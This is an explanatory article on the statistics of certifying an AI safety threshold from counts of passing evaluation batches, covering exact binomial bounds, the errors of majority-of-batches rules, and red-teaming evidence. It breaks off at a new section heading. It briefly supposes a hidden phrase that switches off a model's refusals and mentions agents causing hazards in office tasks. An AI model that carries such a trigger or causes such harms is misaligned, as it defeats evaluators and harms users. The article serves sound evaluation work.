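# Certifying an AI Safety Threshold by Counting Small Evaluation Batches That Pass

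## The claim, the bar and the two ways of being wrong

A pass-rate test checks a safety property of an AI language model, such as refusing to help with dangerous requests. A tester gives the model a set of prompts, a scorer marks each response as a pass (safe) or a fail (unsafe), and the tester compares the share of passes with a required level. Developers run evaluations of this kind before they release a model, fixing problems and testing again. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* described this cycle in September 2026.

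A developer can run the test on one large sample of prompts or on several small batches. Suppose it draws ten small batches, scores each separately, and finds that eight reached the bar. It then announces that the model meets the bar because most of the batches did. That conclusion is about all the responses the model would give, nearly all of which nobody has seen. The batch count supports it only with further assumptions and arithmetic, which the developer has left out.

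### A rate nobody observes

Any such claim covers a population of all the prompts it is about and all the possible runs of each prompt. Repeated runs count because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same request safely once and unsafely the next time. The true pass rate, p, is the share of responses across that population that would be safe. Testers never observe p, so they estimate it from the passes in a random sample. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's true failure rate in the same way, as the expected value of a pass/fail score over randomly drawn prompts and responses, and p is one minus that rate.

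A failure rate depends on what the tester counts as one trial. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses the example of the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but Anthropic did not report how many of those responses were worse than the refusal. Readers can therefore calculate the failure rate per prompt but not per response, even though users encounter individual responses.

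The choice of population matters as much. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which the trade outlet ExecutiveGov describes as performance "across a broader population of similar questions". A safety threshold is nearly always a claim about a broader population. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) goes further and takes real use as the population. It sets out preregistered tests of whether simulated deployment predicts a model's behaviour, with a sample of about 700,000. Ten batches drawn from a developer's own prompt collection are evidence only about that collection. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR how hard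 it is to be sure that results are informative outside the settings tested.

The scorer is often another model. *SafeStart* (2026), which studies how much safety large models lose when they run with fewer of their components active, uses a classifier called Llama Guard 3. A response counts as unsafe if the classifier's output begins with "unsafe", and any output that doesn't fit the expected format counts as safe. Only one of 213,816 outputs didn't fit, and it was a stray "m" followed by "unsafe". That one error doesn't affect the result, but the default rule favours the model being tested.

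Ordinary scoring mistakes do more damage. Feng and colleagues describe a scorer by two numbers, the share of unsafe responses it flags (the true positive rate, TPR) and the share of safe responses it flags by mistake (the false positive rate, FPR). The failure rate that the tester records is then

recorded failure rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true failure rate.

If a scorer never flags a safe response but catches only 60% of the unsafe ones, a model that fails 8% of the time will have a recorded failure rate of 4.8%, and its true pass rate of 92% will be recorded as 95.2%. Feng and colleagues correct for this by having people label a small set of responses, using the labels to estimate how often the scorer flags safe and unsafe responses, and adjusting the bar to match.

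### Ten batches of twenty

The running example assumes a perfect scorer and one response per prompt. A developer sets the bar, p0, at 95% before testing, then draws ten batches of 20 prompts, each batch a new random sample from the same population. Since 95% of 20 is 19, a batch passes if at least 19 of its 20 responses are safe.

| Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| p | true pass rate over the whole population | unknown |
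| p0 | the bar, the pass rate the model must reach | 95% |
| n | prompts in a batch | 20 |
| c | passes a batch needs | 19 |
| m | number of batches | 10 |
| k | batches that must pass | 6, if "most" means a bare majority |

The counting rule certifies the model if at least k of the m batches each have at least c passes out of n. Requiring "most" batches to pass leaves k vague, and a stricter developer might require eight of ten batches, or all ten. The developer has to choose k before seeing the results, because otherwise it could pick a k that its model happens to reach.

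The batch pass probability is the chance that a single batch gets at least c passes, given the true pass rate. It is a different quantity from p, although people may loosely call either one the "pass rate".

Factory inspectors have long used rules like the one for a single batch. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on quality control, defines a plan by the number of items to inspect and the largest number of defects with which the lot still passes. Inspecting twenty responses and passing the batch if at most one is unsafe is such a plan. The counting rule applies this plan to ten batches and bases its decision on how many pass.

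### Two errors

False certification means declaring the threshold met when the model's true pass rate is at or below the bar. Missed certification means failing to certify a model whose true pass rate is above the bar. If the bar is 95%, certifying a model with a true pass rate of 93% is a false certification, and failing to certify one with a true pass rate of 98% is a missed certification.

A test's confidence level concerns false certification. A tester who works at 95% confidence has chosen a rule that certifies at most 5% of the time when p is at or below p0. It is enough to check the rule at p = p0, because a worse model passes less often. (The 95% of the confidence level has nothing to do with the 95% of the bar. A developer could set a bar of 99.9% and test at 90% confidence.)

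Power is the chance that a test certifies a model that exceeds the bar by a stated amount, so higher power means fewer missed certifications. The amount matters because the same test may nearly always certify a 99.5% model but hardly ever a 96% one. EPA's *The Planning Phase of the Data Life Cycle* (2000), an appendix to a US manual on planning radiation surveys for clearing radioactive sites, tells planners to mark out a "gray region" next to the limit, where a decision may be too close to call and a wrong one does relatively little harm. In the running example, a developer might set the gray region from 95% to 98% and require high power only from 98% upwards.

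For a fixed number of prompts, reducing one error increases the other, because a stricter rule certifies fewer bad models but also fewer good ones. The tester can reduce both errors by using more prompts.

A 95% confidence level also does not mean that a certified model has a 95% probability of being safe. If 90 of 100 candidate models are at or below the bar, a test with a 5% false certification rate and 50% power certifies up to 4.5 of them on average, along with 5 of the 10 models above the bar, so nearly half of its certificates could be wrong. The reliability of a certificate depends on the share of tested models that are above the bar, as well as on the test's error rates.

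### The burden of proof

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which the tester assumes is true unless the data provide strong evidence against it. For a safety claim, the null hypothesis is "the model does not meet the bar", and certifying the model means rejecting that hypothesis. Feng and colleagues set up their certification test this way, with "the failure rate is at or above the tolerance" as the null. *C-SafeGen* (2026) likewise certifies a setting of a guardrail system by rejecting the hypothesis that the setting's risk exceeds the limit.

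Statistical practice controls the error of wrongly rejecting the null most tightly, so the null should be the hypothesis that is worse to reject by mistake. EPA has planners describe both errors, work out the consequences of each and decide which is more severe near the limit before they choose the null. In the manual's main scenario, the null is that the land exceeds the release limit. Wrongly rejecting it releases contaminated land, while the opposite mistake wastes money on cleaning land that was already clean. For AI models, the corresponding mistakes are an unsafe release and a needless delay. In Kaur's calculation, a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay, and who starts from even odds, needs a test result that shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of 100.

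This arrangement makes it hard for good models to pass. EPA says that many sites only slightly below the limit will likewise fail unless the owner pays for a large number of measurements. The manual has a second scenario for cases where the main question is whether a site differs from natural background at all. In that scenario the burden is reversed, and the site counts as clean until the measurements show otherwise.

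Reversing the burden of proof would often let a model below the bar pass a safety test. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the model meets the 95% bar, and the tester rejects it only if a model exactly at the bar would do that badly less than 5% of the time. In a batch of 20, such a model gets 17 or fewer passes about 7.5% of the time, so 17 passes (85%) is not enough to reject the null. The tester would need at least four unsafe responses. A model with a true pass rate of 85% would avoid rejection about 65% of the time, and the tester would report no significant evidence of a breach. Worse, a developer could improve its chances of passing by testing less.

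Medical researchers have long made this mistake. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although its investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference they cared about. When they found none, they declared the treatments equally effective, even though the data allowed a gap of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates. Another example in the article is close to counting batches. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks showed a statistically significant effect, so going by the majority would have led to the wrong conclusion. Taken together, the trials showed a clear 22% reduction in deaths.

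Failing to find a breach can be good evidence that there isn't one, if the test would probably have found it. Kaur calculates how often a set of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, would produce no harmful responses. If the model's true harm rate is 1 in 100, that happens 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against such a rate. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, it happens 59.4% of the time, so a clean result is only weak evidence against it.

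### When a high score is the bad outcome

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, distinguishes whether a model behaves as intended from what it would enable someone to accomplish. In tests for dangerous capabilities, a high score, such as completing 95% of a set of hacking tasks, is a bad result. Here p is the rate of success at something harmful, and p0 is a ceiling on that rate.

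The burden of proof stays with whoever claims safety. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi ask when a tester can conclude that the true success rate is below p0. They report that several widely cited findings of "no dangerous capability" came from tests too small for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. A low score on a capability test may also mean only that the testers prompted the model badly or gave it poor tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists the inability to establish upper bounds on capabilities among the basic limits of evaluation. In the running example, a pass is always a safe response and a high p is good.

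### What "the model passed" can mean

Even if p is known exactly, "the model passed" could answer any of three questions. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) works out how much testing each question requires.

The mildest reading of the claim concerns the average over all prompts, which p measures. Random sampling is enough for a guarantee about this average, because the guarantee requires independent draws from the population but no assumptions about the model's internals. The ten batches can provide evidence about the average if the developer does the arithmetic properly.

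Someone else may want to know whether the model meets the bar in every category of prompt, since an average can hide a bad one. Suppose the population has ten equally common categories, and the model gives safe responses 99% of the time in nine of them and 60% of the time in the tenth, say requests about self-harm. The average is 95.1%, so the model meets the bar. A random batch of 20 holds about two self-harm prompts, too few to reveal the problem. Grouping the same 200 results by category would show about 12 passes out of 20 for self-harm, but the counting rule groups them by batch. Checking every category properly also takes more samples. Wu and colleagues prove that when the categories have nothing in common, the number of samples has to grow in proportion to the number of categories, even to find only the worst one. When the categories overlap enough for one shared sample to serve them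 all, the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of categories.

The most demanding reading is that no adversary can find a prompt that makes the model fail. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a phrase that switches off the model's refusals, and the model is otherwise perfect, so its true pass rate is 99.99%. The 200 prompts in the running example will all miss the phrase about 98% of the time, but an attacker who knows the phrase will use it every time. Wu and colleagues show that this problem is general, because a model's failures can all lie in a small region that no tester has queried. Without some knowledge of the model's structure, a finite number of outside queries cannot in general rule that out.

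Testers who care about attackers therefore search for failures instead of sampling at random, which changes what counts as a trial. If an expert sends a hundred probes and bases each one on the previous answer, Kaur counts them all as one trial, so five batches of 20 such probes are not a sample of 100.

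## What one small batch can show

In the running example, a model with a true pass rate of 90% gets at least the required 19 safe responses out of 20 about 39% of the time, so one passing batch is weak evidence that a model meets the 95% bar. A tester can, however, use the number of prompts and passes to calculate a lower limit on the true pass rate.

### The exact lower bound

If every response is safe with the same probability p, and the responses are independent of one another, the number of passes X follows the binomial distribution. The chance of exactly x passes in n prompts is

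P(X = x) = C(n, x) · pˣ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ,

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n responses are the safe ones.

If all 20 responses in a batch are safe, the formula reduces to p²⁰. A model with a true pass rate of 95% produces an all-safe batch 36% of the time, a 90% model 12% of the time and an 80% model about 1% of the time. An all-safe batch is therefore good evidence against a pass rate of 80% but not against 90%. The 95% lower confidence bound, L, is the pass rate at which an all-safe batch has exactly a 5% chance of occurring. Solving L²⁰ = 0.05 gives L = 0.861, or 86.1%.

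If one of the 20 responses is unsafe, the tester adds up the chances of every result at least as good as the one observed, here 19 passes and 20 passes, and solves

L²⁰ + 20 · L¹⁹ · (1 − L) = 0.05.

The lower bound here is 78.4%. In general, the lower bound L after x passes in n trials is the value of p at which P(X ≥ x) = 0.05. Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934. Statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial distribution instead of an approximation. It guarantees that the bound exceeds the true pass rate at most 5% of the time, whatever that rate is. Statistics software computes L as the 5% point of a beta distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1.

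No batch of 20 can establish with 95% confidence that a model's true pass rate is at least 95%, or even 90%. At that confidence level, a perfect score shows only that the true rate is above 86%, and a batch that barely passes shows that it is above 78%. A perfect score supports a 95% claim with only 64% confidence, because a model with a true pass rate of exactly 95% gets a perfect score 36% of the time.

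These bounds are one-sided, so the whole 5% error allowance covers the possibility that the model is worse than its results suggest. Published intervals are often two-sided and allow 2.5% at each end. The two-sided interval for a batch of 20 with no failures starts at 83.2%, so readers should check which kind a report gives before comparing it with a threshold.

### Why ordinary error bars fail near 100%

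The textbook way to put error bars on a pass rate relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. With p̂ for the observed pass rate, the one-sided 95% lower bound is

L = p̂ − 1.645 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The square root estimates how much the pass rate varies between batches, using data from only one batch. If all the responses in a batch of twenty are safe, p̂ is 1, the square root is zero and the lower bound is 100%, which would mean that the model never fails.

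| Passes out of 20 | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 88.1% | 86.1% |
| 19 | 87.0% | 80.4% | 78.4% |
| 18 | 79.0% | 73.8% | 71.7% |

A developer who certified a model whenever the normal bound reached 95% would certify after every batch with no failures. A model exactly at the threshold would then have a 36% chance of certification, about seven times the stated 5%.

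Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that the problem is general. They measure an interval's coverage, the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true rate. For any fixed sample size, the normal interval's coverage falls towards zero as the true rate approaches 0 or 1. Coverage also doesn't improve steadily as the sample grows. For a factory with a true defect rate of 0.5%, the nominal 95% interval has 94.5% coverage with 591 items and 79.2% with 592. At 592 items, the interval calculated from one defect ends just below 0.5%, so every sample with exactly one defect misses the true rate. Textbooks often allow the method if the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least five, but Brown and colleagues prove that coverage can still drop to 87.5% or lower under that rule, even in very large samples.

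Normal intervals are also unreliable for small language model evaluations. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) plot these intervals for several models on a real 20-question test of tool use, and some extend past 100% or have zero width. They also simulated 80,000 evaluations with known true accuracies and between 3 and 100 questions each. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. This shortfall is fairly small, but the simulation drew true accuracies evenly from 0 to 100%, while safety tests mostly concern models near the top of that range. For a model with a true accuracy of 95% and a batch of 20 questions, the two-sided 95% normal interval contains the true accuracy only about 64% of the time.

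The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids the collapse. For each candidate pass rate, it uses the spread that a model with that pass rate would have, instead of the spread in the batch, and keeps the candidates that fit the observed result. The one-sided lower bound is

L = [x + z²/2 − z · √(n · p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)] / (n + z²), with z = 1.645.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this interval or a Bayesian one for small evaluations, and Brown and colleagues make the same recommendation for samples of up to 40. Both groups consider the exact interval too wide for ordinary use.

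For certifying a model, though, the exact bound is the better choice. Brown and colleagues make an exception for cases where coverage must never fall below the stated level, and a tester who promises at most 5% false certifications needs that guarantee. They also warn that the binomial distribution's lopsided shape near its ends affects one-sided bounds more than two-sided ones. The Wilson bound reaches 95% after 52 safe responses in a row, but a model exactly at the bar produces such a run 6.9% of the time, which exceeds the promised 5%. The exact bound requires 59 safe responses in a row.

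Another popular method is the bootstrap, which redraws the sample many times from its own results and measures how much the average varies. It fails on a clean batch for the same reason as the normal method, since every redraw from 20 passes is 20 passes. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. The paper's software reports no statistics below 15 items, so a batch of 20 is just above its limit. According to a count that Arawjo cites, only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

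### How many clean responses a bar requires

Working backwards from the exact bound gives the number of prompts that a bar requires. A model exactly at the bar produces n safe responses in a row with probability p0ⁿ. To keep false certification at 5% or less, the tester needs p0ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p0).

| Bar | Failure rate at the bar | Clean responses needed | Rule of three |
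|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 29 | 30 |
| 95% | 1 in 20 | 59 | 60 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 299 | 300 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,000 |

The last column uses the shortcut n ≈ 3/f. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for a small failure rate f, the natural logarithm of 1 − f is close to −f. After n clean responses, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For a batch of 20, this gives 15%, a little above the exact 13.9%.

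A run of 59 prompts without a failure is the shortest test that can certify a model, but many good models will fail it. A model with a true pass rate of 99%, far above the 95% threshold, passes only 55% of the time. If the developer decides in advance to allow one failure, the test needs 93 prompts, and the same model's chance of passing rises to 76%.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) interprets a clean sample of 20 correctly. Zhu and Chang test a method for detecting faults in a simulated decision-making system, measuring how often it reports a stable fault in a component that has none. They set a tolerance of 20% before the test. The method made no false reports in 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-report rate. They conclude that the rate is within the tolerance, but do not claim that it is zero. A single false report would have raised the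 limit to 21.6%, above the tolerance, and no result from 20 components could have met a tolerance of 10%.

Zhu and Chang's full experiment ran 3,456,000 simulated episodes, but for this question they count components, not episodes. Counting each component separately under each of three levels of demand gives no false reports in 54 cases. That puts an upper limit of 5.4% on the rate of false reports, which they report only as a description.

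A small sample can leave a verdict uncertain even when the score isn't a pass rate. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents a tool that examines a model's internal activity instead of its responses. The tool measures how many standard deviations separate harmful from harmless prompts in that activity, and the pass mark is 3.5. Messenger scored 14 models on three safety concepts, using 16 pairs of prompts per concept, and calculated a bootstrap 95% interval for each of the 42 scores. For 26 scores (62%), the interval included the pass mark, so another set of 16 pairs might well have changed the verdict.

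Messenger recommends reporting the lower end of the interval instead of the score. By that measure, four of the six standard instruction-tuned models that had passed on harmful content would fall below the threshold. One model's score of 8.37 is above the top of its interval, 7.95, because the tool uses whichever direction best separates the sampled prompts, which tends to inflate the score.

### When the harm is rare

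Some harms are serious enough to matter at one response in 10,000 or 100,000. Ruling out those rates at 95% confidence takes 29,956 and 299,572 clean responses. Kaur approaches the problem by asking how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. Suppose the model has either a worrying harm rate, u, or an acceptable one, s. The chance of n clean responses is (1 − u)ⁿ in the worrying case and (1 − s)ⁿ in the acceptable case. The ratio of the two,

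Λ = [(1 − u) / (1 − s)]ⁿ,

is the factor by which a clean run multiplies the odds that the model has the worrying rate. A ratio of 1 means that the run taught the tester nothing, and a ratio of 0.1 means that the odds fell tenfold. To reach a chosen ratio τ, the tester needs

n ≥ ln(τ) / ln[(1 − u) / (1 − s)].

Kaur usually sets s at half of u, since a 50% reduction in harm is the improvement most often claimed in safety reports. With a worrying rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, a tester needs 138 clean prompts to halve the odds that the model has the worrying rate, and 458 to cut them tenfold. One clean batch of 20 only multiplies the odds by 0.90. Even 299 clean prompts, the number that satisfies the zero-failure formula, cut the odds only by a factor of about 4.5. A model with a 1% rate would produce such a run 5% of the time, but a model with a 0.5% rate would produce it only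 22% of the time, so a clean run is weak evidence that the model has the lower rate.

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which any single result could shift the odds within a given testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the worrying rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for rarer harms, developers should stop building bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not say that the worrying rate for help with biological weapons, for example, is below that threshold, because estimates of such rates are few and disputed.

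Where harm is common, a clean result shifts the odds much further. With AdvBench's 520 prompts and a worrying rate of 1%, it divides them by about 14. Kaur emphasises that this is stronger evidence than a single observed failure, but at that rate both results favour the model. A 1% model would average about five harmful responses in 520, so a run with only one still divides the odds by about seven. At a worrying rate of 1 in 1,000, one harmful response counts against the model, raising the odds by a factor of 1.54, while a clean run lowers them by a factor of only 1.30.

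Kaur then applies the arithmetic to eight published safety test suites, with between 250 and 2,100 prompts each. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% harm rate, and none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A clean run on AdvBench puts the harm rate below 0.57%, and a clean run on the largest suite puts it below 0.14%. Comparing two models takes far more data than bounding one model's harm rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model. With the eight suites, that chance ranges from 15% to 59%.

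The audit covers sample size, not the quality of the suites. Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the harm rates. The suites also measure different things. XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions. All of the calculations treat prompts as independent, which favors the developer when many prompts are variations on a few templates. They also assume a fixed scoring rule. Counting borderline responses as harmful raises the measured harm rate, which can make a category testable again.

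A single attempt by a skilled attacker may provide more evidence than thousands of benchmark prompts. Kaur gives the example of a red-teaming campaign that would draw out harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, about as much as they would after 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing lowers the odds only by a factor of 1.5. These percentages are illustrative. To measure the actual success rate against unsafe models, a developer would have to run the campaign on models known to have the dangerous capability, and Kaur found that developers almost never report this rate.

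Engineers of other safety-critical systems ran into this limit decades ago. *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) discusses self-driving cars with a target of one fatality per 10 billion miles. By the rule of three, showing this from road tests alone would take about 30 billion miles without a death. Waymo had driven a little over 20 million miles at the time.

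Zhao and colleagues propose a method, conservative Bayesian inference, that combines test results with what the assessor already has reason to believe. Bayesian statistics normally requires a full probability distribution for the failure rate before testing, and when failures are rare, the answer depends heavily on details of that distribution that nobody can justify. With the conservative method, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then uses the most pessimistic distribution that fits them, so the choice of distribution cannot make the system look safer than those beliefs justify.

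In the running example, suppose a developer can justify 80% confidence, before testing, that the model fails at most 1% of the time. The most pessimistic distribution puts that 80% at a failure rate of exactly 1% and the remaining 20% just above 5%, where a bad model is hardest to catch. After one clean batch of 20, the probability that the model meets the 95% bar is

0.8 · 0.99²⁰ / (0.8 · 0.99²⁰ + 0.2 · 0.95²⁰) = 0.90.

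The probability reaches 95% after 38 clean responses, while the exact test requires 59 for 95% confidence. The difference comes entirely from the initial 80%. For a car, Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from using conventional engineering methods to check simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the vehicle. Those methods mostly don't work on machine-learning components, so a developer would need another basis for the 80%.

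## What a count of passing batches measures

A developer who reports that eight of ten batches reached the bar has measured how often a batch of 20 responses contains at most one unsafe response. That frequency rises with the true pass rate, p, but also depends on the batch size and on how the bar rounds to a whole number of responses. The developer can calculate the chance that the counting rule certifies a model with any given p by applying the binomial formula twice, first to the responses in a batch and then to the batches.

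### From one batch to ten

A batch in the running example passes with 19 or 20 safe responses. Its batch pass probability, q, is therefore

q(p) = p²⁰ + 20 · p¹⁹ · (1 − p).

For a model exactly at the 95% bar, the probability of an all-safe batch is 0.358 and the probability of a batch with one unsafe response is 0.377, so q is 0.736. Factory inspectors do the same calculation. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a page of an engineering statistics handbook, works through a plan that samples 52 items and accepts the lot if no more than three are defective. It assumes a lot so large that removing the sample hardly changes what is left.

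Since the ten batches are separate random samples, the number that pass also follows a binomial distribution, with m trials and a success probability of q. The chance of certification is the sum of its upper terms:

P(certify) = Σ C(m, j) · qʲ · (1 − q)ᵐ⁻ʲ, for j from k to m.

Plotting this chance against p gives the rule's operating characteristic curve. The table lists points on the curve for three choices of k.

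| True pass rate | One batch passes | At least 6 of 10 pass | At least 8 of 10 pass | All 10 pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39.2% | 15.3% | 1.1% | under 0.1% |
| 93% | 58.7% | 60.0% | 14.7% | 0.5% |
| 95% (the bar) | 73.6% | 90.4% | 48.4% | 4.7% |
| 97% | 88.0% | 99.6% | 89.2% | 27.9% |
| 98% | 94.0% | over 99.9% | 98.1% | 53.9% |
| 99% | 98.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 84.4% |

If "most batches" means six of ten, a model exactly at the bar gets a certificate 90% of the time, whereas a test at 95% confidence allows at most 5%. A model at 93%, clearly below the bar, gets one 60% of the time. Requiring eight passing batches rejects nearly all models at 90%, but a model at the bar then gets a certificate only about half the time.

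According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a good inspection plan protects the customer by rejecting lots worse than the agreed level and the supplier by accepting lots that meet it. The six-of-ten rule protects the supplier almost completely but gives the customer little protection until the true pass rate drops to about 90%.

Adding one prompt to each batch can change the error rate more than raising the requirement from six passing batches to eight. Since 95% of 39 is 37.05, a batch of 39 needs 38 passes and can contain only one unsafe response. A batch of 40 also needs 38 passes, so it can contain two. A model at the bar has a 41% chance of passing a batch of 39 prompts and a 68% chance of passing a batch of 40. The six-of-ten rule therefore falsely certifies the model 19% of the time with batches of 39 and 81% of the time with batches of 40. A reader who knows only that "most batches reached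 95%" cannot tell which error rate applies.

### Same count, different results

A model that passes nine of ten batches could have nine perfect scores and a 16, which makes 196 safe responses out of 200, or 98%. It could also have nine 19s and an 18, which makes 189, or 94.5%. In the second case, its overall score is below the bar.

The eight-of-ten rule can go wrong in both directions. It accepts a model with 19 safe responses in each of eight batches and none in the other two, a total of 152 out of 200, but rejects a model with seven perfect batches and 18 safe responses in each of the other three, a total of 194. A model with a constant pass rate would almost never produce the first pattern. A tester who saw it would suspect that the two batches with no safe responses differed from the rest, but the rule would still certify the model.

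In general, if K batches pass, the number of safe responses lies between cK and nK + (c − 1)(m − K).

| Batches that pass | Possible safe responses out of 200 | Chance of at least this many at the bar | 95% lower bound on p from the count alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 114 to 192 | 90.4% | 88.3% |
| 7 | 133 to 194 | 74.2% | 90.0% |
| 8 | 152 to 196 | 48.4% | 91.6% |
| 9 | 171 to 198 | 21.4% | 93.3% |
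| 10 | 190 to 200 | 4.7% | 95.1% |

The last column treats each batch as a single trial. With eight passes in ten trials, the exact binomial method gives a 95% lower bound of 0.493 on q, the batch pass probability. This corresponds to a true pass rate of 91.6%, so a reader who knows only that eight of the ten batches passed can claim, with 95% confidence, only that p is at least 91.6%.

If all 200 responses are independent and have the same chance p of being safe, the total number of safe responses is a sufficient statistic, meaning it contains all the information the responses give about p. The batch boundaries add none, but under the counting rule they can still decide the verdict. Suppose that 192 of the 200 responses are safe and the developer deals all 200 into ten batches at random. In 83% of the possible arrangements, at least eight batches pass and the model is certified. In the other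 17%, only six or seven pass and the model fails.

### The threshold that a fixed share implies

Under a counting rule that requires a fixed share of batches, more data does not reduce both kinds of error. As the number of batches grows, the share that pass settles at q, the batch pass probability. A rule that requires a share s then certifies almost every model with q(p) above s and almost no model with q(p) below s. The threshold that the rule really applies is therefore the value of p that solves

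q(p) = s.

| Share of batches required | Implied threshold for p |
|---|---|
| 50% | 91.7% |
| 60% | 93.2% |
| 70% | 94.5% |
| 80% | 95.9% |
| 90% | 97.3% |

None of these thresholds is the 95% that the developer announced. To get 95%, the developer would have to require 73.6% of batches to pass, a share it would have to calculate. That share applies only to batches of 20. With batches of 100 and 95 passes required in each, the implied threshold for a bare majority rises from 91.7% to about 94%.

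If certification requires only a bare majority of batches to pass, running more batches makes a wrong verdict more likely for any model whose true rate is between 91.7% and 95%. A model at 93% has a 60% chance of being certified with ten batches and a 95% chance with 100. With 1,000 batches it is virtually certain to be certified, even though the 20,000 responses would leave no real doubt that it is below the 95% bar.

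An 80% requirement has the opposite problem, because it can reject a model that meets the bar. The chance of false certification at the bar falls from 48% with ten batches to about 9% with 100 and almost zero with 1,000. But the chance of certifying a 95.5% model, which meets the bar, also falls, from 60% to about 31% and then about 2%. Each of this model's batches has a 77% chance of passing, so with more batches the share that pass settles just below the required 80%.

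The choice of k can change which of two models looks safer. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) had four AI agents attempt 110 ordinary office tasks five times each. The tasks had hidden hazards, such as a calendar entry that would reveal a colleague's resignation. It counts attempts at a task instead of batches of prompts, but the rule has the same form, with m = 5. When a task counted as safe only if all five attempts were safe, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 23.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.1%. When one safe attempt was enough, DeepSeek scored 51.8% and Gemini 46.4%.

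If every attempt by a model had the same chance p of being safe, the expected scores would be p⁵ under the strict rule and 1 − (1 − p)⁵ under the lenient one. Both increase with p, so the same model should lead under both rules, apart from chance. The order changed because the chance of a safe attempt varied between tasks. Gemini had both safe and unsafe attempts in about 23% of tasks, and DeepSeek in about 43%. These tasks count as failures under the strict rule and as successes under the lenient one. Li and colleagues prefer the strict rule because a single breach at work can cause irreversible harm.

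### Choosing k so that the error rate holds

A developer can turn the counting rule into a valid test by using the binomial distribution to choose k, the number of batches that must pass, instead of requiring "most" of them to pass. The correct k is the smallest number for which a model exactly at the bar has at most a 5% chance of passing k or more batches. Models below the bar have an even lower chance, because the slope of q(p), 380 · p¹⁸ · (1 − p), is positive for every p between 0 and 1.

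In the running example, requiring nine of ten batches to pass is too lenient, with a false certification rate of 21.4%. All ten must pass, which lowers the rate to 4.7%. With nine batches or fewer, even requiring every batch to pass is too lenient, since a model at the bar passes all nine 6.3% of the time.

With more batches, the developer can certify even if some fail. At least 19 of 20 batches must pass, or 43 of 50, or 82 of 100. The required share falls from 100% towards 73.6% as batches are added, so no single percentage works for every number of batches.

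The developer could also change how many safe responses a batch needs to pass. If all 20 must be safe, a model at the bar passes 36% of its batches, and requiring seven of ten batches to pass keeps false certification at 3.0%. This rule has slightly more power than the all-ten rule, certifying a 98% model 56% of the time instead of 54% and a 99% model 91% of the time instead of 84%. If 18 safe responses are enough, however, a model at the bar passes all ten batches 46% of the time, so no choice of k gives a valid test with ten batches.

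Calibration controls how often the rule certifies bad models, but individual verdicts can still look perverse. The all-ten rule certifies a model with one unsafe response in every batch, which has 190 safe responses out of 200, but rejects a model with 198 if its two unsafe responses fall in the same batch. The error rate stays controlled because the first pattern is rare. Ten unsafe responses placed at random among the 200 fall one to a batch about once in 2,200 times.

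The calibrated rule also rejects many good models. A model that responds safely 98% of the time has a 46% chance of failing it, which is higher than its chance of failing a test based on the total number of safe responses.

### Vote counting in research reviews

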